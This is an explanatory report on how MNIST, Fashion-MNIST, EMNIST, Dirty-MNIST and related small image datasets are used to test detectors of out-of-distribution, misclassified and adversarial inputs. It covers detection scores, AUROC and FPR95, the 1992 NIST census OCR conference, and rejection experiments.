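# MNIST and similar small image sets as tests for detecting unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

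## What are MNIST and its relatives, and what does it mean to detect an unreliable prediction?

MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Machine learning researchers have used it since 1998 to train and test classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. The classes in MNIST are the ten digits, so a classifier trained on it will label even a picture of a boot as a digit, sometimes with high probability. Many researchers therefore work on detectors. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold, so that a person or another program can set the prediction aside. MNIST and a handful of data sets in the same small format are a common first test for a new detector.

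### The data sets

Each MNIST image shows a handwritten digit on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has a value from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink), so the classifier receives 784 numbers. The digits come from a larger archive at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend the set to people who want to try methods on real data "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting".

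Several later data sets copy MNIST's format so that researchers can switch to them by changing little more than a file address. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made *Fashion-MNIST* from the catalogue of Zalando, an online clothes shop. They took front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products, trimmed the edges, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened and centred the result, inverted the brightness and removed the colour. Inverting the brightness turns a dark shoe on a pale page into a bright shape on black, like an MNIST digit. Clothes are harder to classify than digits. The best method on clothes in their comparison, a support-vector machine, got 89.7% of the test images right, against 97.3% for the same method on MNIST.

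To build EMNIST, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) went back to the NIST archive and converted all 814,255 characters in it, including letters. They slightly blurred each 128-by-128 black-and-white scan, cropped it to the character, centred it in a square with a two-pixel border and shrank it to 28 by 28. The set has six versions. Letters, which merges capitals and small letters, is the natural choice for testing a digit classifier on unfamiliar handwriting. Its reported size varies. A table in the EMNIST paper lists 103,600 images in 37 classes, but the paper's text describes 26 classes. NIST lists 145,600 images in 26 classes, and galilai-group's *EMNIST* page splits that total into 124,800 for training and 20,800 for testing.

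*Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) introduced Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters taken from 35 books of the 18th century. Most Japanese readers today cannot read the script. A single class can contain several quite different shapes because scribes wrote the same syllable in more than one way. An 18-layer neural network that reached 99.56% accuracy on MNIST reached 97.82% on Kuzushiji-MNIST. notMNIST, another close imitation of MNIST, contains the letters A to J in many computer fonts. It has a large uncleaned part and a small part that its maker cleaned by hand.

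The other three sets are in colour and slightly larger, at 32 by 32 pixels with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues cropped the digits of SVHN (Street View House Numbers) from photographs of buildings, with blur, shadows and odd fonts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday things. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky describes both as labelled subsets of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images.

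| Data set | Year | Training / test images | Format | Classes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28 grey | 10 handwritten digits | NIST handwriting archive |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2017 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28 grey | 10 kinds of clothes, shoes and bags | Zalando catalogue |
| EMNIST Letters | 2017 | 124,800 / 20,800 | 28×28 grey | 26 handwritten letters | NIST handwriting archive |
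| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 2018 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28 grey | 10 cursive Japanese characters | 18th-century books |
| notMNIST | 2011 | about 500,000 uncleaned / 19,000 cleaned | 28×28 grey | Letters A to J | Computer fonts |
| SVHN | 2011 | 73,257 / 26,032, plus 531,131 easier extras for training | 32×32 colour | 10 digits | Google Street View |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 colour | 10 animals and vehicles | 80 Million Tiny Images |
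| CIFAR-100 | 2009 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 colour | 100 animals, plants, objects and scenes | 80 Million Tiny Images |

Some of these sets are much closer to each other than their names suggest. EMNIST Letters and MNIST come from the same archive, so a handwritten O and a handwritten 0 may look almost identical. SVHN has the same ten classes as MNIST, but its images look almost nothing like MNIST's. CIFAR-10 has classes for cars and large trucks but excludes pickup trucks from both, while CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks.

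### From pixels to probabilities

The simplest digit classifier multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It does this ten times, with a separate set of weights for each digit. A neural network puts further layers of such sums between the pixels and the final ten sums, with a simple non-linear step after each added layer (commonly, replacing negative results with zero). Both kinds of classifier end with ten numbers called logits, one per class, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit.

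To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax formula. For logits z₁ to z₁₀, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₁₀ / T)]

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take only three classes, with logits 5, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 169.5, so the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 after rounding. Raising T to 2 flattens them to 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. The order of the classes stays the same at any temperature, so the answer does too, and only the stated confidence moves. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights again and again so that the probability of the correct label rises.

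Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". This reflects what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed set assumption, that no classes exist except those in the data. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the three logits above gives −5, −7 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If low logits overall are a sign of an unfamiliar image, softmax discards that information.

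The largest of the ten probabilities is the usual measure of confidence. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.88 are right 88 times in 100. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, and a classifier that is calibrated on familiar images may not be on others. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment that corrupted test images at five levels of severity. For every method compared, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the corruption got worse.

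### Three reasons to distrust a prediction

A digit classifier can misread an image that comes from the same source as its training data, which is called an in-distribution (ID) image. This report calls such a mistake an ordinary error. The network with 99.56% accuracy in the Kuzushiji-MNIST paper made roughly 44 of these errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images. In each case the correct digit was one of the network's possible answers, but it chose another, perhaps because someone had closed the top of a 4 so that it looked like a 9.

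An image can also come from a different source than the training data, which makes it out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. If the image shows something absent from the training classes, such as a letter or a sandal, the change is called a semantic shift, and every answer the classifier could give is wrong. If it shows a known class with a changed look, such as a house number from SVHN, the change is called a covariate shift, and a good enough classifier might find the correct answer. Many images show both changes at once. In *OpenOOD*, a large software benchmark for detectors, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reserve the term OOD detection for semantic shift because they think a classifier should cope with a change of look. Valdenegro-Toro defines the term more broadly and would also reject images of dogs whose breed is missing from the training set.

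Researchers call unfamiliar images near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they hardly resemble it, but they draw the boundary differently even for MNIST. Yang and colleagues count Fashion-MNIST and notMNIST as near because their background style is similar to MNIST's, and they count textures, CIFAR-10 and photographs of objects and places as far. Valdenegro-Toro puts Fashion-MNIST in the far group, along with Kuzushiji-MNIST. A claim of good "near-OOD" results on digits is therefore hard to interpret without the list of data sets.

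The remaining case involves an opponent. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers usually limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which most often caps the change to any single pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the condition is

|x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel k.

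If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, an attacker can change a pixel at 0.5 to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, and can change all 784 pixels at once. A person still sees the same digit, so the correct answer has not changed. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel to lower the correct digit's logit or raise a wrong one.

A detector can do well on one of these problems and badly on another. Checking for low confidence may catch the ambiguous 4 but miss the sandal. An adversarial image may receive very high confidence, since the attacker can aim for that too. The most important difference for testing is that an attacker can adapt to the detector, while ordinary errors and unfamiliar images do not. Results on a fixed batch of altered images therefore show little about how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about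 it and tries to evade it. Testing against such an attacker is called adaptive evaluation.

### The standard experiment

The usual test for unfamiliar images has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the training images of one data set, say the 60,000 from MNIST.
2. Mix that set's test images with test images from another set, say 10,000 digits with 10,000 garments from Fashion-MNIST.
3. Give every image in the mixture a score. The plainest choice is the largest softmax probability.
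4. Choose a threshold λ, accept the images that score at least λ and flag the rest.

The experimenter knows where each image came from and can count the mistakes, but the detector can use only the image and the classifier.

All images must reach the classifier in one format, so a test of MNIST against CIFAR-10 involves either shrinking the photographs and removing their colour or enlarging the digits and copying them into three colour channels. The second set should also contain no images of the classes in the first. When Yang and colleagues paired CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, they removed 1,207 images because they showed CIFAR-10 classes. They also require that a detector not reduce the classifier's accuracy on familiar images. Methods that only compute a score from a trained classifier meet this requirement automatically, but methods that change how the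 classifier is trained may not.

In real use, nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up, so it is sensible to set the threshold λ using familiar images alone, for example at the level that accepts 95% of them.

One variant needs only one data set. The experimenter trains the classifier on six of the ten digits and treats the other four as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues repeat this over five splits and average the results. All the images share the same paper, pens and processing, so the detector cannot succeed by detecting a different background. However, the classifier is no longer the standard ten-digit one. Researchers often call this variant open set recognition, although the aim is the same.

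The same design, with small changes, covers the other two problems. The detector has to separate correctly classified test images from misclassified ones to catch ordinary errors, and original images from their altered copies to catch adversarial examples. In the version for unfamiliar images, a misread digit counts as familiar, so flagging it lowers the detector's score, even though a user would welcome the warning.

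### AUROC and FPR95

A stricter threshold lets fewer garments through but also rejects more good digits. The most common summary measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

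Suppose four familiar images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar images score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. Pairing each familiar image with each unfamiliar one gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs.

- 0.99 is higher than all three unfamiliar scores: 3 pairs in the right order.
- 0.97 is also higher than all three: 3 more.
- 0.90 is higher than 0.70 and 0.50 but lower than 0.95: 2 more.
- 0.60 is higher only than 0.50: 1 more.

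The total is 9 of 12, so the AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half a pair.) The name comes from an equivalent calculation, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted as the threshold is lowered step by step from the top. For these scores, its height is 0.50 over the first third of the horizontal axis, 0.75 over the second and 1 over the last. The area under it is (0.50 + 0.75 + 1) / 3, which is also 0.75.

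FPR95 describes one point on that curve. It is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. With only four familiar images, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold must be 0.60. The unfamiliar images at 0.95 and 0.70 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 2/3, or 0.67. A single image can change these results a lot. If the familiar image at 0.60 had scored 0.96 instead, the threshold could have been 0.90, FPR95 would have halved to 0.33, and the AUROC would have risen to 11/12, or 0.92. Real tests use thousands of images, so their results vary less, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of familiar images, which include many of the ordinary errors.

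Papers differ on which group they call "positive". Yang and colleagues treat familiar images as positive. Valdenegro-Toro labels unfamiliar images 1 and familiar ones 0, and gives higher scores to the unfamiliar. The AUROC stays the same if a paper reverses both the labels and the direction of the score, because the same pairs are in the right order, but reversing only one by mistake turns 0.75 into 0.25. FPR95 changes even when both are reversed, because it becomes the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching all three unfamiliar images means flagging every image that scores up to 0.95. That includes two of the four familiar images, so FPR95 is 0.50, compared with 0.67 under the other convention. From here on, familiar images are the positive group, a higher score means more familiar, and a false positive is an unfamiliar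 image that the detector accepts.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which may matter a great deal to users. On a test with 10,000 digits and 10,000 garments, a detector with an FPR95 of 0.10 flags 500 digits and 9,000 garments, so about 5% of its alarms are false. If the test has only 100 garments, the detector still flags 500 digits but only 90 garments, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Yang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does vary with the mixture, so it is hard to compare between tests of different sizes.

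Valdenegro-Toro gives a full-size example of the experiment, with MNIST as the familiar set and Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar one. The network used MC-dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off each time and averages the outputs. The score came from the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all ten classes are equal. The AUROC was 0.97, so a random garment scored as more familiar than a random digit about 3 times in 100. Some garments had very low entropy, as clear digits do, and some malformed digits had high entropy, so no threshold could separate the two sets completely.

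## Why are handwritten digits used to test whether a classifier can tell when it is wrong?

Researchers test detectors of unfamiliar images on handwritten digits because a digit classifier is quick to train and rarely wrong on familiar images, and because they can control exactly how the test images differ from the training images. In the standard experiment, they decide which images are familiar and which are not. A mismatch arose by accident in 1992, when the US government tested digit readers from 26 organisations. Many of the organisations had trained their readers on one group of people's handwriting, but the test used another group's. MNIST's makers later mixed the two groups of writers so that training and test digits would match. Researchers now reintroduce mismatches on purpose to test detectors.

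### The 1992 test

For almost three decades, vendors had told the US Census Bureau that machines would soon read handwriting. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports how the Bureau and NIST tested this claim, using single characters already cut out of forms. Entrants received training characters written by 2,100 permanent census field workers, but could train on their own data instead. The 58,646 test digits came from 500 high-school students, who had filled in the forms as a short exercise in class.

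The competing systems had error rates on the digits from 1.56% to 20.72%, and about half were below 5%. A person who classified the first 10,000 test digits, at about two per second, got 1.57% wrong. Many competitors had expected to do far better. According to *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of digit classifiers by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, they had measured errors of under 1% on digits held back from the training set.

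NIST then measured how much of the gap came from the data. It trained one classifier on digits by 450 writers from one source and tested it on blocks of 50 writers from either the same source or the other one. The classifier labels a digit by comparing it with stored training digits, giving the closest ones the most weight.

| Training digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
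|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

When trained on census workers' digits, the classifier made four times as many errors on students' digits as on those of other census workers. When trained on students' digits, it did about equally well on both groups. The students' digits therefore seem to have covered most of the census workers' styles, but not the other way round. One known difference is that the students put a bar through their 7s far more often. Kodak submitted two versions of its system that differed only in whether the training digits included barred 7s, and including them cut the error from 4.7% to 4.1%.

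Wilkinson and colleagues do not consider it proven that the students' digits were harder because bored teenagers wrote them. An older program had cut the census workers' forms into single characters, and it often failed on digits that touched or overlapped. It produced 53,449 digits from 500 forms, about 9% fewer than the newer program produced from the students' forms. If the lost digits were the hard ones, the census set was easy partly because of the software. The results for capital letters also fit the boredom explanation badly. Error was 14.2% and 16.5% when training and testing used the same source, and about 19% when they used different sources, whichever was used for training, so neither source covered the handwriting in the other.

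The report told potential buyers not to rely on its rankings. Its only recommendation to them was to "use your own application-specific data" and test any system thoroughly in a realistic setting.

### How MNIST removed the mismatch

LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had given up on two earlier sets of digits. One came from 12 cooperative friends and was too easy, as classifiers soon passed 99% accuracy. The other came from handwritten postcodes and was too small. It had only 2,007 test digits, so a 3% error rate meant only about 60 mistakes.

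The NIST data were large enough for the group's methods, which matched a classifier's capacity (roughly, its number of adjustable weights) to the amount and complexity of the training data. But the methods also assumed that training and test data came from the same distribution, and the mismatch violated that assumption. LeCun and colleagues therefore divided the students' digits by writer, with 250 students for training and the other 250 for testing, which gave nearly 30,000 digits in each set. They added census workers' digits to bring each set to 60,000, scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in a larger field. Their experiments used only 10,000 of the test digits, the size of today's standard test set, and other researchers recovered the remaining 50,000 much later.

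A network with 99% accuracy on MNIST has therefore been shown to work on new writers, but only on the same kinds of writers as in its training data. LeCun and colleagues accepted that a mismatch between training data and real inputs can happen, but thought it "prudent (and usually possible) to guard against it" by training on the kind of data a system will meet. This is sound advice for building a digit reader, but it removed the shift between training and test data that a detector should notice, so researchers testing detectors now have to introduce a shift from another source.

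### Rejecting doubtful digits

Most entrants in 1992 also submitted a confidence for each answer. NIST could then work out what would happen if a system rejected its least confident answers and left those digits to a person. This is the detection of ordinary errors under an older name. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, write the error rate among the remaining digits as

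e(r) = [e(0) − f(r)] / (1 − r)

where r is the share of digits rejected, e(0) is the error rate without rejection, and f(r) is the share of all digits that are both wrong and rejected. Suppose a system with 5% error rejects 2% of its digits. If all of those are errors, f is 0.02 and the error rate falls to 0.03 / 0.98, or 3.1%. If the system rejects digits at random, only one in twenty of them is an error, f is 0.001, and the error rate stays at 5%.

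The real systems fell between these extremes, and 23 of the 26 followed much the same pattern. As a system rejected more digits, the chance that the next rejected digit was an error fell in proportion to the number of errors left. High accuracy did not guarantee useful confidence scores. The system with the lowest error rate, 1.56%, had by far the worst rejection curve. The person who classified 10,000 digits had an error rate of 0.35% after rejecting 1.22% of them. At the same rejection rate, every system's error rate was more than four times as high.

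One entrant got an unusually efficient rejection curve by deliberately submitting illegal characters in place of some digits. Each one counted as an error until the system rejected it, and these characters made up about 90% of the answers it rejected. This made the rejection look better by making the classifier worse, which is a good reason to read any result on error detection alongside the classifier's accuracy.

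LeCun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MNIST. For most of their classifiers, they measured the share of test digits they had to reject to bring the error rate on the rest down to 0.5%. LeNet 1 and LeNet 4 are early convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns at every position in the image. Boosted LeNet 4 adds up the outputs of three such networks, the later ones trained largely on digits that were hard for the earlier ones. The last column is calculated from the raw error rate and shows the share that a perfect method, which rejects only errors, would need to reject.

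| Classifier | Raw error | Rejected to reach 0.5% error | Rejected by a perfect method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted LeNet 4 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| LeNet 4 with a local classifier as last layer | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| LeNet 4 with nearest neighbours as last layer | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Soft margin classifier (a support-vector machine) | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Tangent distance (nearest neighbours, allowing for small distortions) | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
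| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Nearest neighbours on pixels | 2.4% | 8.1% | 1.9% |

LeNet 4 rejected about 180 digits, only about 60 of which it had misread. Nearest neighbours rejected 810, roughly three-quarters of which it had read correctly. Five classifiers had the same raw error but needed to reject between 1.4% and 1.9% of digits. That range spans only 50 digits, so the order among those five may be partly luck. LeCun and colleagues nevertheless wrote that rejection matters more than raw error in many applications.

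They also described a problem that MNIST does not cover. A program that reads a whole postcode must first cut it into digits, and sometimes it cuts in the wrong place. The classifier then receives a piece of a digit, or parts of two, and should reject it as a non-character. All MNIST images show whole digits, so the results in the table cover only ordinary errors. Rejecting non-characters is an early practical case of out-of-distribution detection.

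### Short training runs and few ordinary errors

In 1995, LeNet 4 took 14 days to train on a workstation, and the boosted version took 35. By 2020, a good MNIST classifier could be trained in less than a minute with a few dozen lines of code (Greydanus, 2020, *Scaling down Deep Learning*). This speed helps research on detectors because researchers need to train many networks, and a result from only one is weak evidence. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) shows that networks trained on the same data can disagree widely about an unfamiliar image. The image's softmax entropy may be low in one network, high in another and anywhere in between in others, so a researcher who trains only one could easily mistake a lucky result for a good method.

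Recent work relies heavily on how little compute it takes to train on such small images. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) retrains a classifier 1,000 times on resampled digits to see how much its probabilities change. *σTransfer* (2026) tunes an uncertainty setting on a network 128 units wide and checks whether the same setting works on one 4,096 units wide, with ten pairs of runs on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This check requires training the wide network too.

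High accuracy also makes a detector's failures easier to explain. Mukhoti and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-100 classify about 80% of test images correctly, so they misclassify roughly 2,000 of 10,000 familiar images. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects only 500, so it must accept at least 1,500 of the misclassified ones. If the misclassified images have low scores, the threshold has to be low too, and unfamiliar images are also accepted. An MNIST network with 44 errors avoids this problem, since the threshold could reject all 44 and another 456 digits. When a detector does badly on MNIST, ordinary errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

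Classifiers make so few ordinary errors on MNIST that those errors are hard to study. The bootstrap study used only 1,000 training and 100 test images and shortened the training, because high accuracy is too easy to reach on the full set and the outputs would have varied too little.

Small images also make some exact calculations practical, including proofs that no change within a perturbation budget alters a network's answer. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use exact calculations to detect batches of unfamiliar images. Their model, a probabilistic circuit, builds the probability of a whole image from sums and products of probabilities for groups of pixels. Each step in the circuit gives its own probability, whose average over familiar images can be calculated exactly from the trained circuit. The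 test compares these averages with those from a new batch and flags the batch if the distance is too large. The threshold comes from a formula, so the test needs no extra familiar images. If the test uses every step, the computation needed for the averages can grow with the cube of the circuit's size, so the method is better suited to small problems. It also judges whole batches and cannot pick out a single unfamiliar image.

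### Shifts that the experimenter controls

Nobody in 1992 could say how much the students' writing differed from the census workers', or how much of the difference came from the software. When experimenters create a shift artificially, they know its size and cause. Rotating the test digits by 10, 20 or 30 degrees gives sets that differ only in the angle, and a good detector should become less sure as the angle grows. The labels stay correct for small angles, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

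*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does something similar with brightness on Fashion-MNIST, adding random noise to every pixel and raising the average of the noise from 0 to 0.5 in steps. At each step, it repeats a statistical test 100 times and counts how often the detector's scores differ from those at zero. The resulting curve shows how large a shift must be for the detector to detect it, which is more informative than a single AUROC against a data set whose distance from the training data is unknown.

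Mu and Gilmer (2019) built MNIST-C, a ready-made collection of such changes, by choosing 15 of 31 ways to corrupt an image. They looked for corruptions that lower a network's accuracy, leave the digit readable, could plausibly happen and do not duplicate each other. They then compared a plain network with several others, including one trained to withstand adversarial changes.

| Test images | Plain network | Adversarially trained network |
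|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22% | 98.40% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 44.64% |
| Rotation | 93.73% | 91.51% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% |
| Edges only | 67.17% | 79.76% |
| Shifted position | 56.33% | 53.75% |
| Average over the 15 corruptions | 90.68% | 78.84% |

Mu and Gilmer's averages, 91.21% and 80.06%, are slightly higher because they include the clean images as a sixteenth condition. Two corruptions, shifting the digit and reducing it to edges, cause more than half of the plain network's errors on corrupted digits. The network probably handles shifts badly because every MNIST training digit is centered in its image. Since so many of the errors come from two corruptions, results for single corruptions are more useful than the average.

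The adversarially trained network does much worse on brightness and fog. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found such a network in effect rounds each pixel to black or white. Small changes to a pixel rarely affect the rounding, but brightening the whole image can. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found severe drops in accuracy after adversarial training, while a network trained with random noise did better than the plain one.

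The benchmark works only if the corruptions are new to the network. When Mu and Gilmer trained on all 31 corruptions, average accuracy rose to 98.0%. When they left one out of training and tested on it, accuracy averaged 91.7%, barely above the 90.4% reached without training on any corruptions.

Later papers reuse the name MNIST-C for different sets, which makes comparison difficult. *RECAP* (2026) trains on clean digits and tests on an "MNIST-C" with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, including snow and frost, which Mu and Gilmer left out of their 15. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) applies the idea to BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images at 28 by 28 pixels. It uses 11 corruptions at five levels and tracks whether the range of probabilities that a method gives for each class widens as the images get worse.

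Experimenters can also control which classes appear, for example by holding four of the ten digits back from training. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) sorts the ten classes into a positive and a negative group and then changes the data between training and testing. In one version, the kinds of image change. In the other, the range of images stays the same, but the relation between image and label changes. A detector that uses only the images is unlikely to notice the second change. The paper's stated reason for choosing these data sets is mostly that earlier studies of shift had used them.

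### Deliberately ambiguous digits

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, like a 4 that could be a 9, and more training data will not settle it. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. Or the image may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case training on similar images would help. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind a detector of unfamiliar images should measure.

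Several networks trained on the same data can tell the two apart, because

entropy of the average prediction = disagreement between networks + average entropy of each network

Suppose two networks both give an image a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction, so the disagreement is zero and the image is ambiguous. If instead one network is certain of a 4 and the other is certain of a 9, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of that entropy comes from disagreement. A detector that uses only the entropy of the average cannot distinguish these cases.

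MNIST has so few ambiguous digits that this flaw hardly shows, so Mukhoti and colleagues made more. They trained a network to compress digits into short codes and turn codes back into images, then blended the codes of two digits to get an image that resembles both. Other networks labeled the images, and the researchers used disagreement between those networks to remove images that didn't look like any digit. Ambiguous-MNIST, the resulting dataset, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines these with the same number of training and test images from MNIST.

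On this set, a single network's softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones well. It did not separate Fashion-MNIST garments from the digits, because the garments' entropies spanned the whole range. A measure of how close an image's internal features lie to those of the training data did separate them, but in only one of the three network designs. Another experiment shows that the weakness of softmax entropy is harder to see with clean data. A program tried to pick the most informative images for a person to label next. On clean digits, the classifier reached 90% accuracy after 245 labels when the program used softmax entropy, and after 160 when it used the feature measure. With 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, accuracy never got past about 50% with softmax entropy, but reached 70% after 240 labels with the feature measure.

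Dirty-MNIST has become a common test for methods that claim to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls it the "primary community standard" for Bayesian neural networks, which work with a range of possible weights instead of a single set. That study measures accuracy on MNIST and uses AUROC to measure how well the network separates clear digits from ambiguous ones, and all digits from garments. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same three-part test and describes the dataset as controlled yet complex. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses Dirty-MNIST to test whether its method still works when the familiar data are noisy. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) makes the task harder by making some digits much rarer than others.

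One weakness of these ambiguous digits is that their degree of ambiguity was determined using networks. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collects people's judgements of the images instead. It uses digits to avoid the confounding variables of natural photographs. It also reports 1,392 duplicates in Ambiguous-MNIST and none in MNIST.

### The fruit-fly argument

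Greydanus defends small experiments in general by comparing MNIST to the fruit fly. Geneticists learned a great deal about inheritance from flies because flies are cheap and breed in days, and their findings helped guide the study of the human genome. Greydanus argues that researchers can likewise try many ideas on digits and take the best ones to larger problems, and lists dropout, the Adam training algorithm, convolutional networks and two kinds of image generator as inventions that began on MNIST.

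The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Convolutional networks are older than MNIST, and LeCun and colleagues developed LeNet 1 on postcode digits. The list also leaves out ideas that worked on digits but failed elsewhere, so it cannot show how often results on small datasets carry over.

Greydanus points out that a simple linear classifier gets 94% on MNIST and almost every neural network gets over 99%, so MNIST scores are little help in deciding which design is better. Researchers also cannot regenerate the set with more noise or a different resolution. Greydanus proposes a replacement, MNIST-1D, which turns each digit into a line of 40 numbers that a short program can stretch, shift and add noise to. On MNIST-1D, a linear classifier gets 32%, a fully connected network 68% and a convolutional network 94%. In a further experiment, which takes minutes to repeat, Greydanus shuffled the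 positions of the numbers. The convolutional network fell to 56% and the other two scores did not change, which is strong evidence that the convolutional network's advantage comes from using the order of neighbouring points.

The paper presents small experiments as a complement to large ones and says that researchers should always plan for how a finding will scale. For example, in one of its own experiments, Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, the non-linear step between a network's layers. The function clearly beat the standard choices on MNIST-1D but was only average on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

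## How do classifiers' own outputs reveal unfamiliar images, and how well does this work on digits?

For each image, a classifier computes logits, probabilities, and hundreds of intermediate values in its inner layers. Most detectors turn some of these values into one familiarity score, and many work on a trained classifier without retraining it. On MNIST, even the simplest score separates digits from garments and photographs almost completely. Letters are harder to separate from digits. The ranking of the methods changes when the familiar images are photographs instead of digits.

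### Scores from the logits

The usual baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their score is simply the largest softmax probability:

s(x) = max pᵢ

An image with logits 4, 1 and 0 has exponentials of 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so its score is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against taking such a number literally, because the exponential grows so fast that a small rise in one logit can move nearly all the probability to one class. Their MNIST classifier, a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units, gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. But detection depends only on the order of the scores, and most digits scored even higher than the noise, so the AUROC was still 0.90. The score also separated misread digits, which had an average confidence of 86%,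 from correctly read ones, with an AUROC of 0.97.

The energy score keeps the information about the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) defines an energy E for each image, and its negative serves as the familiarity score:

s(x) = −E(x) = T · log[exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

where K is the number of classes. With T = 1, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give log 58.3, or about 4.07. If every logit falls by 10, the softmax confidence stays at 0.94, but the energy score drops to −5.93. At this temperature, a simple equation connects the two scores:

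log(max pᵢ) = max zᵢ − log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

For the example, 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, which is the logarithm of 0.94. Both terms in the subtraction tend to be larger for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful difference. In the paper's example, a familiar image and a house number from SVHN had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Familiar images have lower energy. Valdenegro-Toro describes the reverse, and following that description would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

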